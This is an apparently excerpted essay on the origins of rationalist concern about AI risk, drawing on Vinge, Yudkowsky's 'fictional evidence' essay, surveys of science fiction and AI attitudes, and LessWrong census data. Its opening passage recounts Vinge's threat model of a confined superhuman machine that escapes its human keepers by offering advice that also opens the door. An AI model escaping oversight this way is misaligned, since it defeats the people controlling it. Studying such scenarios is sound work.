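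Vinge, an award-winning science-fiction writer, also considered two ways of keeping a superhuman machine safe and rejected both. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed confining the machine and examining its answers before using them. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Every minute the masters spent thinking would give the prisoner almost two years to plan, and the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that also opened the door. The other safeguard was to build in rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid fictional robots to harm people and are the genre's most famous safety measure. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would build machines without them.

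Vinge thought the result could be "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening. But he thought nobody could prevent it, even if every government in the world was terrified. He believed people could at most influence how it began, and he wasn't sure what would help. He suggested more work on connecting people to computers, so that humans might become superhuman themselves. Vinge had noticed the danger, believed in it and described it in public seven years before the Singularity Institute opened, but he treated it more as something to live through than to stop.

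Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction like him felt the problem first because they try to work out in detail what technology might do. They used to put superhuman minds millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable, and it was coming soon. He compared this to an opaque wall across the future. He didn't welcome the conclusion, because he had wanted to write about interstellar empires. If he was right, the advantage came from practice in following a premise through to its consequences, which few people get from watching a film about robots. But the theory is flattering to science-fiction writers, and his only evidence was his impressions of his colleagues.

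In 1998, Yudkowsky described his own reading to the Extropians. He had grown up wanting to upload his mind into a computer, walk through his favourite science-fiction and fantasy worlds, and build his own planet. Then he borrowed a collection of Vinge's work from the library and read, on page 47, that human history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. His first thought was "Yes, he's right", and he published "Staring into the Singularity" a few months later.

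The sentence that converted him is a forecast that would have fitted easily into Vinge's NASA paper. Science fiction helped by leading him, as a teenager, to a book that contained it. The fiction he had read before then had given him pleasant daydreams, which he said the forecast replaced. The forecast didn't make him afraid, even though Vinge had been discussing extinction in public for three years by then.

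### Yudkowsky's case against arguing from films

Yudkowsky called the mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from invented stories "generalization from fictional evidence", a phrase that LessWrong's page of that name traces to a talk he gave in 2003. He explained the mistake in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, where he wrote that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a reference to the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

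His main complaint was that a story cannot contain probabilities. He illustrated this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien spaceship carrying a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent probability and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 percent probability. A real author has to pick one, and every choice makes the story less likely to come true. If a plot has ten independent details and each is 70 percent likely, the chance that all of them are right is

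0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or less than 3 percent, although each detail seemed reasonable when the author chose it.

Science fiction can also give a discussion the wrong starting point. Yudkowsky described the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a "100-bit proposition". One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim, so a claim this specific begins with odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. It takes 98 bits of evidence to raise the odds to 1 to 4, where the claim is worth discussing, and only ten more to raise them to 256 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to find the right possibility to consider. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has taken the possibility from a scriptwriter without that evidence.

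Films also differ from the early arguments in consistent ways. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that nobody makes films in which humankind goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

| | Typical film | Early written arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Why the AI is dangerous | It is an enemy that wants to rule or destroy people | It has a use for the matter people are made of |
| How the conflict goes | A long war, which human heroes may win | It may be over almost at once |
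| What AIs are like | One kind of machine, with a recognisable personality | Many possible minds, depending on how people build them |

Yudkowsky thought audiences didn't believe the *Terminator* films but still treated them as if they were a historical precedent from somewhere else. He pointed out that people who had watched the films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. But he thought that if someone proposed building a very smart AI, viewers would ask whether that had led to nuclear war last time.

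Yudkowsky had caught himself doing the same. In a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has advanced implants but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of someone who didn't exist. The slip suggests that he knew Vinge's novels well and that knowing about the fallacy was not enough to protect him from it.

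The habit is hard to break partly because, as the political scientist Daniel Drezner notes in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, there are few real events to compare with the arrival of human-level AI, so even experts use vivid fictional examples in their warnings. Yudkowsky's essay is fairly good evidence that science fiction got in his way when he talked to outsiders. It is weaker evidence that those outsiders would otherwise have agreed with him, since people who hear a strange argument can usually find some reason to reject it.

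### The "scifi cluster" and the fan fiction

The organiser of the 2012 LessWrong census found that respondents who gave a high probability to one of cryonics, radical life extension, the many-worlds interpretation, aliens and the idea that everyone lives in a simulation were more likely to give a high probability to the others. The organiser called this a "scifi cluster" and included catastrophic risk in it. The name refers to how the beliefs sound, and the census didn't ask whether respondents had read science fiction.

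Two years later, *2014 Survey Results* reported much the same pattern under a different name, the "Agrees with the Sequences Factor", and added atheism and support for MIRI to the list. The earlier name suggests that members got these opinions from novels, and the later one that they got them from Yudkowsky. The correlations fit either explanation. Agreement with MIRI's mission correlated at 0.29 with the probability a person gave to life extension, 0.26 with many worlds, 0.22 with cryonics and 0.19 with the simulation idea. These correlations are modest, since even the largest, when squared, means that the two answers share less than 9 percent of their variation.

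The 2014 report called it weird that belief in global catastrophic risk correlated negatively with most of the cluster, including support for MIRI's mission (−0.17). The most likely explanation is that the label was misleading. The 2012 results list the average answer to this question, 71 percent, as the chance of "no catastrophic risk", and the 2014 average was 72 percent. If people in 2014 were also giving the chance that humanity would avoid a catastrophe, MIRI's supporters were more worried than other members, as one would expect.

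The 2012 census recorded how many hours a week people spent reading, and the 2014 census recorded how many books they read, but neither recorded what kind of reading it was. The surveys therefore can't show whether members read more science fiction than other programmers of their age, or whether the members who read more of it worried more about AI.

The surveys did cover one work of fiction, Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which retells the story as if Harry had grown up learning to think like a scientist. It had brought 22.1 percent of respondents to LessWrong in the 2012 survey and 25.6 percent (385 people) in the 2014 survey. Only 1.1 percent (17 people) in 2014 had come through any other fiction. Yudkowsky explained why he wrote stories in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains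 and Closet Goblins*. He said that "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience", so a reader who wants to feel what good reasoning is like needs a character who does it.

The referral figures are the clearest evidence that fiction built the community, but they give little support to the claim about science fiction, because the book is fantasy and its readers arrived after the worry about AI was already well established on the site. The founder recruited a quarter of the community with his own novel, which is a good example of a founder effect.

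### Experiments and surveys on fiction and attitudes to AI

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of frightening the public with images from films. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results in Good Authority, a website on politics research. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked people which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample got this question before the ones about the weapons and half got it after, to see whether a reminder of the films changed people's answers.

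Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect overall. Carpenter had found the same for the phrase in an earlier survey and concluded that people feared the weapons themselves, whatever they were called. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and even more opposed if the researchers had just reminded them of it. This happened only among the most devoted viewers.

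That exception matters because the claim about rationalists concerns people who have consumed a lot of science fiction. Young and Carpenter assigned the reminder at random, so it probably affected the devoted viewers' answers, although effects found in one subgroup after a negative overall result are often flukes. They couldn't randomly assign how much science fiction people had watched over their lives, so the difference between devoted viewers and everyone else may come from the sort of person who watches it.

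For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a larger study, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. When asked what first came to mind about AI, 11 percent mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people named *The Terminator* or its AI, Skynet. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control, but the odds of such an answer were about a third higher with each step up in how often people followed technology news.

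Watching science fiction also had almost no relation to how people's support for AI changed over the six months. On a scale from 0 to 4, the difference between people who watched it nearly every day and people who hardly ever did was about 0.06 points. Larger differences appeared only in combination with other habits:

| Group | Compared on | Predicted support for AI in autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
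| People who regularly follow technology news | Science fiction: never / regularly | 2.30 / 2.89 |
| People who regularly watch science fiction | Talking about technology: never / regularly | 2.65 / 1.77 |

Science fiction was thus associated with more support among followers of the news, while talking about technology was associated with much less support among science-fiction fans. The early rationalists presumably followed the news, talked about technology and consumed science fiction. The published coefficients add up to a difference of about +0.09, close to zero, for somebody who does all three nearly every day compared with somebody who does none. All the combinations together explained less than one extra percent of the variation in attitudes. The survey also measured support for AI in general, and somebody can support AI research while fearing where it may lead, as Yudkowsky did in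 2001.

Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw pictures of either menacing fictional AIs or friendly robots, along with a text presenting AI as progress or as a threat. Support for AI was lowest when a menacing picture went with a threatening text, and highest when a friendly picture went with a hopeful one. The pictures may have worked mainly by reinforcing the text's argument. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a science fiction fan who never encounters the argument for AI risk may enjoy a film about menacing AI without becoming more concerned about real AI.

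The most recent study, *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), gives some support to the idea that fiction makes the danger easier to dismiss. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none in technical subjects, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction hadn't influenced them, though seven of those had mentioned it anyway.

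The students found it easy to imagine a terrible future with AI, usually with help from a film, and much harder to imagine a good one in detail. But they typically placed the terrible future 100 to 200 years away, and a few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so exaggerated. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots. This is plausible given the interviews, but the study didn't test it by presenting the same concern with and without the resemblance. Students in the second group relied less on films and more on their own experience of chatbots, so fiction probably mattered most when there was little real AI to observe, as when the rationalists began to worry.

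*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction* reviews English-language research published up to 2025. It similarly concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on the public depends heavily on context.

### The millions who saw "The Terminator"

Tens of millions of people saw *The Terminator*, and hardly any of them became worried about AI, so science fiction was clearly not enough by itself. It could still have made the worry more likely, because an outcome can become much more likely and still be very rare.

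Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million people had seen such films by 2005 and 1,000 of them were seriously worried about AI, compared with 100 among another 100 million who hadn't seen them. Worry would then be ten times as common among viewers, even though 99.999 percent of them were not seriously worried. Checking for a real difference like this would require knowing how common the worry was among people who hadn't seen the films, which the size of the audience doesn't show.

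The films also explain the early concern less well than the books do. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* describes how the genre grew from a literature of young men in the 1950s and 1960s into something with general appeal. Because nearly everyone knows what Skynet is, that knowledge can't explain why one small group worried. Far fewer people read Vinge closely enough to argue about one character's missing hardware, and those who did encountered an author who was also making the argument outside his novels.

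## What community surveys show about members' reasoning and views on AI

In 2009, 166 people filled in the first LessWrong census. It can show how common the traits were among the people who later gathered around the founders, and whether members with a given trait worried about AI more than members without it. It can't show what the founders were like when they began to worry, because Yudkowsky had already been warning about AI for about seven years.

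### Who answers the census

The census is voluntary, and nearly all its data are self-reported, including IQ. It drew 1,090 responses in 2011, 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 279 in 2024. Many respondents only read the site. In *2011 Survey Results*, only 519 of that year's respondents were confirmed to have ever posted, and in 2014 half had never written even a comment. Some of the most committed members are missing too. The 2012 organiser knew people who had more or less built their lives around the community but never took the survey, and a friend who missed it because she spent her time in the chat channel.

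The 2011 census respondents were 89 percent male and 27 years old on average, and about a third were computer scientists. The census has no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show by itself that a trait is over-represented. The closest substitute is a survey of the readers of Alexander's blog. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents, more than twenty times as many as the 2024 LessWrong census. About 13 percent of those who answered the question called themselves rationalists or LessWrongers, 44 percent "sorta" did, and 44 percent did not. People in the last group read one of the community's main writers without joining the community. Most of the answers are public, so a researcher could compare this group's answers with the members' answers.

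The recent censuses have fewer respondents, who are more devoted. The share who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences rose from 28 percent in 2014 to 41 percent in 2024. Any change in opinion over that decade may partly reflect a change in who answers the survey.

### The likeliest disaster

In 2011, 2012 and 2014 the organisers asked which of eight disasters was most likely to wipe out more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100.

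| Census | Responses | Chose unfriendly AI | Chose an engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 16.5% | 17.8% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 13.5% | 23.0% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 16.2% | 20.6% |

Engineered pandemics ranked first in every survey, and in 2012 environmental collapse also ranked above AI. AI's share was only slightly higher than the 12.5 percent each disaster would have received if respondents had picked at random. One reader of the 2011 results noted that 38.5 percent of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, and wondered whether the Singularity Institute had explained the problem badly. Another replied that if 83.5 percent had chosen AI, people would have called it groupthink.

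These figures probably understate how much members worried about AI, because the most likely disaster is not necessarily the most important one. A pandemic that killed 90 percent of people would leave about 800 million survivors, who might rebuild, while an AI that took apart the planet for materials would leave nobody. One commenter described a person who thinks an AI catastrophe is half as likely as a nuclear one but would be a thousand times as bad. That person should worry about AI 500 times as much, but should still choose "nuclear war" on the census because it is more likely.

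The question's end-of-century deadline mattered too. Among 2014 respondents who named a year for the Singularity, the median answer was 2090, and a quarter said 2150 or later. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2150 has to choose another disaster for this century, even if they are sure that AI will eventually kill everyone.

Members also disagreed about how to respond to the result. In the comments under *2014 Survey Results*, one reader pointed out that pandemics had come first for years but the community had done almost nothing to prevent them, and resolved to do more. Others answered that the United States already spent about $6 billion a year on biosecurity, and that a typical member would do more good by leaving pandemics to the World Health Organization and working on risks that everyone else was ignoring. The same argument from neglect favoured AI in the expected-value calculations.

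Respondents' 2014 ratings of MIRI measure support more directly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.9 for its mission and 3.2 for its effectiveness. Most members seem to have thought the problem was real, though only about one in six considered AI the most likely cause of mass death.

### How views changed after 2014

The 2023 and 2024 results don't include the question about the most likely disaster, but three other questions go back far enough to show a change.

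| Census | Average chance of a catastrophe killing over 90% of people by 2100 | Median year for the Singularity | Work or study in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 32% | 2080 | 3.9% |
| 2014 | 28% | 2090 | 2.8% |
| 2022 | 41% | 2043 | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 42% | 2040 | 15.6% |
| 2024 | 39% | 2040 | 15.4% |

Between 2014 and 2022, members' predicted date for the Singularity moved almost half a century earlier, and they became noticeably more pessimistic about catastrophe. Stable traits such as autism or childhood science fiction reading can't explain these changes, since they presumably didn't become more common among members. Progress in AI is the obvious explanation for the earlier date. The catastrophe question covers every kind of disaster, so the 2020 pandemic may have contributed to the pessimism.

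The share of LessWrong census respondents working or studying in AI rose about fivefold. The census can't show whether this happened because members took AI risk seriously enough to change careers or because the AI industry grew and its employees discovered LessWrong.

People who work on these risks full-time are about as pessimistic as ordinary members. In February 2026, 59 leading people in existential risk and AI safety gave a median 25 percent chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100. The median LessWrong respondent in 2024 gave 30 percent for a catastrophe of any kind, including ones that leave hundreds of millions alive. If a special trait determined how much people worry, one might expect those who made a career of these risks to differ more from ordinary members.

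The LessWrong census still includes few questions about AI. A reader asked why *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) had no questions about language models, and the organiser replied that they were among the questions cut to shorten it.

### A question that people read backwards

Until 2023, respondents estimated the chance that humanity would reach 2100 *without* a catastrophe, so the table shows 100 minus their average. The 2014 results labeled these answers "P Global Catastrophic Risk", although they were chances of avoiding one, which is probably why MIRI's supporters seemed less worried than other members.

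The later heading was almost certainly wrong. In 2012, under the heading "No catastrophic risk", a quarter of respondents answered 55 or less, half answered 80 or less and three quarters answered 90 or less. All three figures were the same in 2014. If the question had changed its meaning, most members would have gone from thinking a catastrophe unlikely to thinking it likely in two years, and the figures would have matched only by coincidence. The organiser of the 2023 census noticed that the heading contradicted the question, and in 2024 asked for the chance of a catastrophe directly. The average answer fell from 58 to 39, close to the 42 expected from subtracting 58 from 100.

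With the sign corrected, people who expected a catastrophe also gave a little more money to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (a correlation of 0.13).

The 2011 organiser reported that people who expected a catastrophe were more likely to believe in aliens, and found this puzzling for the second census running. On the corrected reading of the 2014 data, optimists believed in aliens slightly more, so the organiser may have read the earlier answers backwards too.

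### Consequentialism, torture and dust specks

About six in ten respondents identify with consequentialism, and the share has barely changed: it was 62.4 percent in 2011, 62 percent in 2012, 60 percent in 2014, 61.7 percent in *2022 Survey Results*, 63.9 percent in 2023 and 61.8 percent in 2024. Deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, never exceeded 8 percent. More than half the respondents in 2012 hadn't taken the previous census, so something other than the same people answering again must keep the share steady. The community may attract consequentialists, or it may keep teaching newcomers from the same essays.

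In 2012 the survey's organiser included a puzzle of Yudkowsky's to test whether people who called themselves consequentialists would also accept the view's harder implications. The question was whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. The speck is a slight, soon-forgotten irritation, but 3^^^3 is the tower of exponents from Pascal's Mugging, far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. If each speck does even a minute amount of harm and harms add up, the specks are worse by an unimaginable margin, and one should choose the torture, as Yudkowsky did.

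More members chose the specks (36.8 percent) than the torture (22.1 percent), while 19 percent were unsure and about a fifth skipped the question. The census included 735 consequentialists, and 261 people chose the torture. Even if all 261 were consequentialists, at most 36 percent of consequentialists chose it. The others weren't necessarily inconsistent, because a consequentialist can believe that no number of trivial irritations is as bad as a tortured life. But that means refusing to add everything up, which is how Bostrom reached his conclusion about the galaxies.

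In 2023, survey respondents rated from 1 to 7 how well the label "risk-neutral" fitted them. A risk-neutral person sees no difference between saving 100 lives for certain and a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000, because the expected number of lives saved is the same. The average rating was 3.1, and only 14 percent rated themselves above the midpoint. The question didn't specify what was at risk, and people can sensibly be cautious with their own savings but not with money given to charity. Still, the average is low for a group with a reputation for weighing outcomes by their probability.

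Responses to the torture puzzle also show the limits of Yudkowsky's influence. Another 2012 question concerned Newcomb's problem, in which a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly offers two boxes. One box holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million, but only if the being predicted that the person would take that box alone. Yudkowsky had argued for taking the one box, and 61.4 percent of respondents agreed with him, while 6.6 percent would take both. Yet most did not side with him on torture. Members may have adopted his conclusions only where these were easy to accept, or they may have found his argument about the boxes stronger.

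### Calibration

Calibration, or how well people's confidence matches how often they are right, is one of the few reasoning skills that a questionnaire can test objectively. LessWrong's members seemed well calibrated one year but not the next.

In 2011 respondents guessed when Isaac Newton published his *Principia* (1687) and said how confident they were of being close. Their average confidence was 34 percent, and 42 percent were right. People who were more than 50 percent sure had excellent calibration, although 29 percent of those who claimed complete certainty were wrong. In 2012 respondents guessed the birth year of Thomas Bayes (1701), and those who were about 50 percent sure were right only 17 percent of the time. The organiser called the results "atrocious" and checked whether newcomers were to blame, but about 210 members with at least two years in the community did just as badly.

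The average confidence in 2012 was again 34 percent, but the share of correct answers fell from 42 percent to about 16 percent. The 2012 question was harder, and the organiser suggested that many members had assumed Bayes lived later than he did because Bayesian statistics is fairly modern. When everybody answers the same single question, they can all be misled in the same way, so neither result is much evidence of members' calibration in general.

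The 2014 census was a better test because it had ten questions. Its organiser thought the results were horrible, citing a question about the best-selling computer game that only 44 percent of those who were completely certain got right. A commenter who added up the probabilities found that the average person expected to get 4.79 answers right and got 4.40. The commenter thought this excess, about four percentage points per question, was fairly small by the standards of research on overconfidence. Members were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. For example, 87 percent knew which Norse god was called the All-Father, but average confidence was only 75 percent.

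It isn't clear that the community taught anyone this skill. The organiser found veterans no better than newcomers. The commenter found slightly less overconfidence among members with closer ties, but the correlation was −0.085, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation between people. Graduates of the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops expected, on average, 0.15 more correct answers than they got, compared with 0.39 for everyone. People with high test scores did as well as the graduates, so the workshops may have attracted able people rather than taught the skill.

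A later organiser scored 80 people's forecasts from the 2023 census, on questions such as whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024. The score was the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, so a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25. The average score was 0.213 for all 80 people and 0.212 for those who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences.

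Alexander's defence of taking ideas seriously depends on people being able to tell good arguments from bad ones. There is little evidence in the census that members judge their own knowledge unusually well, though answering trivia questions and making one-year forecasts are very different from assessing arguments about superhuman machines.

### Comfort with standing out

The organisers have seldom asked about embarrassment, the trait insiders cite most in their explanations. The closest question is from 2024, when 36 percent of respondents said they were very comfortable "speaking truth against social pressure", 50 percent somewhat comfortable and 14 percent not at all comfortable. The organiser didn't believe these answers, because more people said they were comfortable with this than with calibration. People who have never had to defy their colleagues may well overestimate their willingness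 to do it.

A 2012 survey question about anonymity is closer to a report of behaviour. About 40 percent of respondents either posted under their real names or had names that were easy to find. Another 26 percent were hard to identify but wouldn't mind being identified, and 14 percent said anonymity was very important to them. Most respondents thus said they could tolerate having their names attached to LessWrong, but by then it was a busy website with local meetups, and being publicly linked to such a community would have taken more nerve in 2000.

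In the same census, 453 people took a standard personality test. Their average scores were at the 61st percentile for openness to new experience, the 41st for agreeableness, the 37th for neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious or upset) and the 30th for extraversion. The low agreeableness fits the idea that members care less about pleasing others, and the low neuroticism counts against the rival explanation that they worried about AI because they were anxious by temperament. The organiser distrusted these results because the percentiles compare members with other people who take personality tests online, and because some members got confusing scores.

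### Money, cryonics and meat

Members' actions, such as donating to MIRI, are better evidence that they take ideas seriously than their opinions of themselves. In 2014, at least three quarters of respondents reported giving nothing to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality in the past year. The average was $512 because a few people gave a great deal. In total, 1,011 respondents reported giving the two organisations about $517,000, roughly a quarter of the amount they reported giving to charity.

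More than a third of respondents were students and the median income was about $31,000, so many of them had little to give. Even so, most people who approved of MIRI's mission didn't donate to it. The figures fit a community in which many people find the argument about AI risk persuasive but only a small minority acts on it. That minority may matter most in explaining the community's early concern, because a handful of generous donors could keep a small institute running.

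Answers about cryonics show the difference between belief and action more clearly. A commenter on the 2011 survey results compared 822 respondents by the strength of their ties to the community. Members with stronger ties gave a lower probability that a person frozen today would ever be revived, but they were more likely to have signed up or to be considering it. This suggests that signing up is not just a matter of enthusiasm about the chances of revival.

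An expected-value calculation shows how this can make sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives revival a 10 percent chance and would pay $1 million for a second life. Cryonics is then worth $100,000 to them, and they should sign up if it costs less. A newcomer who gives revival a 50 percent chance has a much stronger reason to sign up, but may never have thought to act on that belief.

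The commenters considered other explanations, including chance, greater age and income, and less procrastination. Age is an unlikely explanation, because the same analysis found no age difference between members with strong and weak ties. The commenter also found that strongly tied members were less likely to give cryonics odds above 50 percent, but no more likely to give it odds below 10 percent. The pattern is good evidence that strongly tied members were more willing to act on a long shot, but it leaves open whether the community had taught them this or whether people who act on long shots tend to stay. The organiser of the 2012 census found no link between time in the community and the odds people gave cryonics, so the difference in belief may have been due to chance.

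In the census each year, many respondents also say they would like to sign up but haven't got around to it.

| Census | Signed up | Want to, but haven't got around to it | Signed up, as a share of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 44 | 178 | 20% |
| 2014 | 64 | 272 | 19% |
| 2023 | 24 | 113 | 18% |
| 2024 | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Only about one in five respondents who wanted cryonics and lived where it was available had signed up. Overall, 4 or 5 percent of respondents had signed up, which is presumably many times the rate among other people their age.

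The surveys show a similar pattern in diet. In 2012, 12.4 percent of respondents were vegetarian, compared with 3.2 percent of American adults, according to a figure the organiser quoted. Among effective altruists, who discuss animal suffering much more, about 46 percent were vegetarian or vegan in 2024. These groups seem to contain an unusual number of people who change their habits because of an argument, although some were no doubt vegetarian already and joined because they had found others who agreed.

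### Who worries most

The analysis of 822 respondents also gives the best published evidence on which members worried about AI. The commenter measured members' ties to the community by combining how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been around, and their karma, the points that other users award for good posts. Members with stronger ties more often chose unfriendly AI as the most likely disaster. They expected the Singularity sooner and gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding catastrophe. They were also more likely to be consequentialists and to believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended.

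Survey respondents who had read more of the founder's writing worried more about AI. They were also more likely to share his ethics and his opinions on physics, which have no obvious connection with AI. This is what we would expect if readers learned these views from him. The commenter reported that the differences were statistically reliable, but not how large they were.

Selection could produce the same pattern. A newcomer who finds the talk of AI silly will probably stop reading after a few essays, while one who already agrees will read the rest. Karma adds to the problem because people tend to reward posts they agree with. The results held when the commenter left out time in the community, but the two remaining measures depend most on liking what one reads. Distinguishing teaching from selection would require following the same people from their first visit.

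In effective altruism, a neighbouring community with different founders, deeper involvement also goes with concern about the far future, including AI, and again nobody knows which came first. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reported on two surveys by the company AE Studio, one of alignment researchers and one of effective altruists, with about 375 respondents in all. It concluded, among other things, that effective altruists considered AI risk less promising as a cause than global health or animal welfare. A commenter on the report who had worked with much larger samples called this overstated. In those samples, global poverty was only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare was well behind both. The overall average also hid the fact that the most engaged effective altruists favoured work to protect the long-term future.

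The many-worlds question is a sharper test of whether members formed their own opinions. The 2012 organiser asked whether members could solve the basic equation of quantum mechanics, as the commenter on Swartz's post had hoped, and 14.8 percent said they could. Those members gave many worlds an average probability of 54.3 percent, against 51.3 percent among those who couldn't, a difference small enough to be chance. Most members evidently hadn't reached their view by working through the physics, so they must have relied on somebody else's judgement, most likely Yudkowsky's. But doing so didn't take them far from what the better-informed members thought, so understanding the equations wouldn't have changed their minds much.

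Teaching can't easily explain everything in the data, though. Members who approved of MIRI's mission in 2014 also tended to believe in many worlds and cryonics. They could have picked up their views on MIRI and many worlds from the Sequences, but the link with cryonics is harder to explain this way. In 2011, members with stronger ties to the community worried more about AI but gave cryonics lower odds. If those ties were all that mattered, people who gave cryonics high odds should have been less concerned about AI and less likely to approve of MIRI's mission, but in 2014 they were more likely to approve of it.

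Something other than exposure must have linked the two beliefs. One possibility is a general readiness to believe that technology will transform human life, for better or worse, which members could have had before they saw LessWrong. That readiness is more like a trait than something they learned there, though it doesn't quite match any of the five traits. This inference is tentative because it combines two censuses taken three years apart, and because approving of MIRI is not the same as fearing AI.

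Sex may account for part of the link between members' traits and their belief in futuristic technology. In LessWrong's 2011 survey, men gave a 24.7 percent chance that someone now living would reach the age of 1,000, while women gave 9.2 percent, and the gap was about as wide in 2012. Any trait more common in men will therefore tend to go with belief in futuristic technology among members, even if it has no effect on that belief.

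## How common autism is in the community's surveys

In 2010 Roko, a LessWrong user, read that people with Asperger's syndrome are more likely than others to think like consequentialists, and wondered whether consequentialists are also more likely to have Asperger's. (Asperger's was a name for autism in people without delayed speech or low intelligence, until psychiatrists merged it into the wider autism diagnosis.) In *Do you have High-Functioning Asperger’s Syndrome?*, Roko invited readers to take the Autism Quotient (AQ), a 50-item questionnaire about autistic traits, and report their scores. Surveys over the next ten years suggest that autism is more common in the community than in the general population, though perhaps not much more common than among other young men who like mathematics. Hardly anybody has looked into whether autistic members worry more about AI.

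### How autism might lead to worry about AI

Roko's post didn't mention AI risk, but it suggests one way autism could have contributed to the early worry about it. If autism makes people more consequentialist, and consequentialists care more about the billions of people an AI might kill, then autistic people might be quicker to take the danger seriously.

The first step is weaker in reverse, which is how Roko hoped to use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 percent of people are autistic, and that 40 percent of autistic people are consequentialists, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 8 are autistic consequentialists and 98 are consequentialists who aren't autistic. Even a club that admitted only consequentialists would be about 7.5 percent autistic. That is nearly four times the usual rate, but more than nine in ten members would still not be autistic.

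Roko's readers discussed another possible link, since one of the diagnostic criteria in the post was an "all-absorbing narrow interest" and someone who spends years thinking about superhuman machines might seem to have one. A reader who knew the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows thought this criterion fitted them worst, because most of them were generalists. Another replied that many people would consider the members' obsession with the Singularity a narrow interest. A third recalled an expert's remark that the narrow interest can be "the universe" or "life", as long as it doesn't earn the person status among their neighbours. That reading makes the criterion very broad. Someone later complained that an obsession with physics counts as a symptom but an obsession with football doesn't.

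People outside the community have made the connection more bluntly. One article about Roko's Basilisk raised the possibility that the whole affair was a "referendum on autism". The Basilisk is a thought experiment, by the same Roko, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. Some members talk about the group in similar terms. Asked in the 2012 census to describe LessWrong in 140 characters, one respondent wrote of useful information "hidden among aspy nonsense".

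In *Assortative Mating And Autism*, Scott Alexander questions the assumption behind much of this, suggesting that a highly analytical programmer may not be on a continuum with autism at all. He thinks autistic people are quite likely to be analytical, but analytical people may be much less likely to be autistic.

### The Asperger's polls

*Aspergers Poll Results* (Roko, 2010) reported that four of the 82 people who answered the first poll, or 5 percent, had a diagnosis of Asperger's. Respondents had an average Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) score of 27, and 26 percent scored 32 or more, which counts as high. Only five scored 16, about the average in the general population, or below.

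Four more people had no diagnosis but ticked all the criteria Roko had listed, and Roko counted each of them as half a case. On that basis LessWrong would have "roughly 25 times" the usual rate of Asperger's, which Roko took to be 0.36 percent. The arithmetic actually gives

(4 + 4 × ½) / 82 = 7.3 percent, and 7.3 / 0.36 ≈ 20

Readers raised the more serious objection that Roko had announced that the poll was about Asperger's, so people who suspected they had it were more likely to take part. One reader cited a science blog that had asked about sexual orientation in its surveys. About 5 percent of respondents were gay when the question was part of a survey on something else, compared with about 15 percent when the blog announced the subject in advance.

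The same reader calculated how strong the bias would have to be to explain Roko's result. LessWrong had about 8,000 visitors a day, so at the usual rate about 29 of them would have Asperger's. If 14 percent of those 29 had answered the poll, they would have supplied all four diagnosed respondents. Only about 1 percent of all visitors took part, so people with Asperger's would have had to be about 14 times as likely to answer. The reader thought a difference that large was possible, because the poll was behind a link at the end of a long post about Asperger's. Someone else pointed out that autistic people enjoy things like multiple-choice tests with numerical scores.

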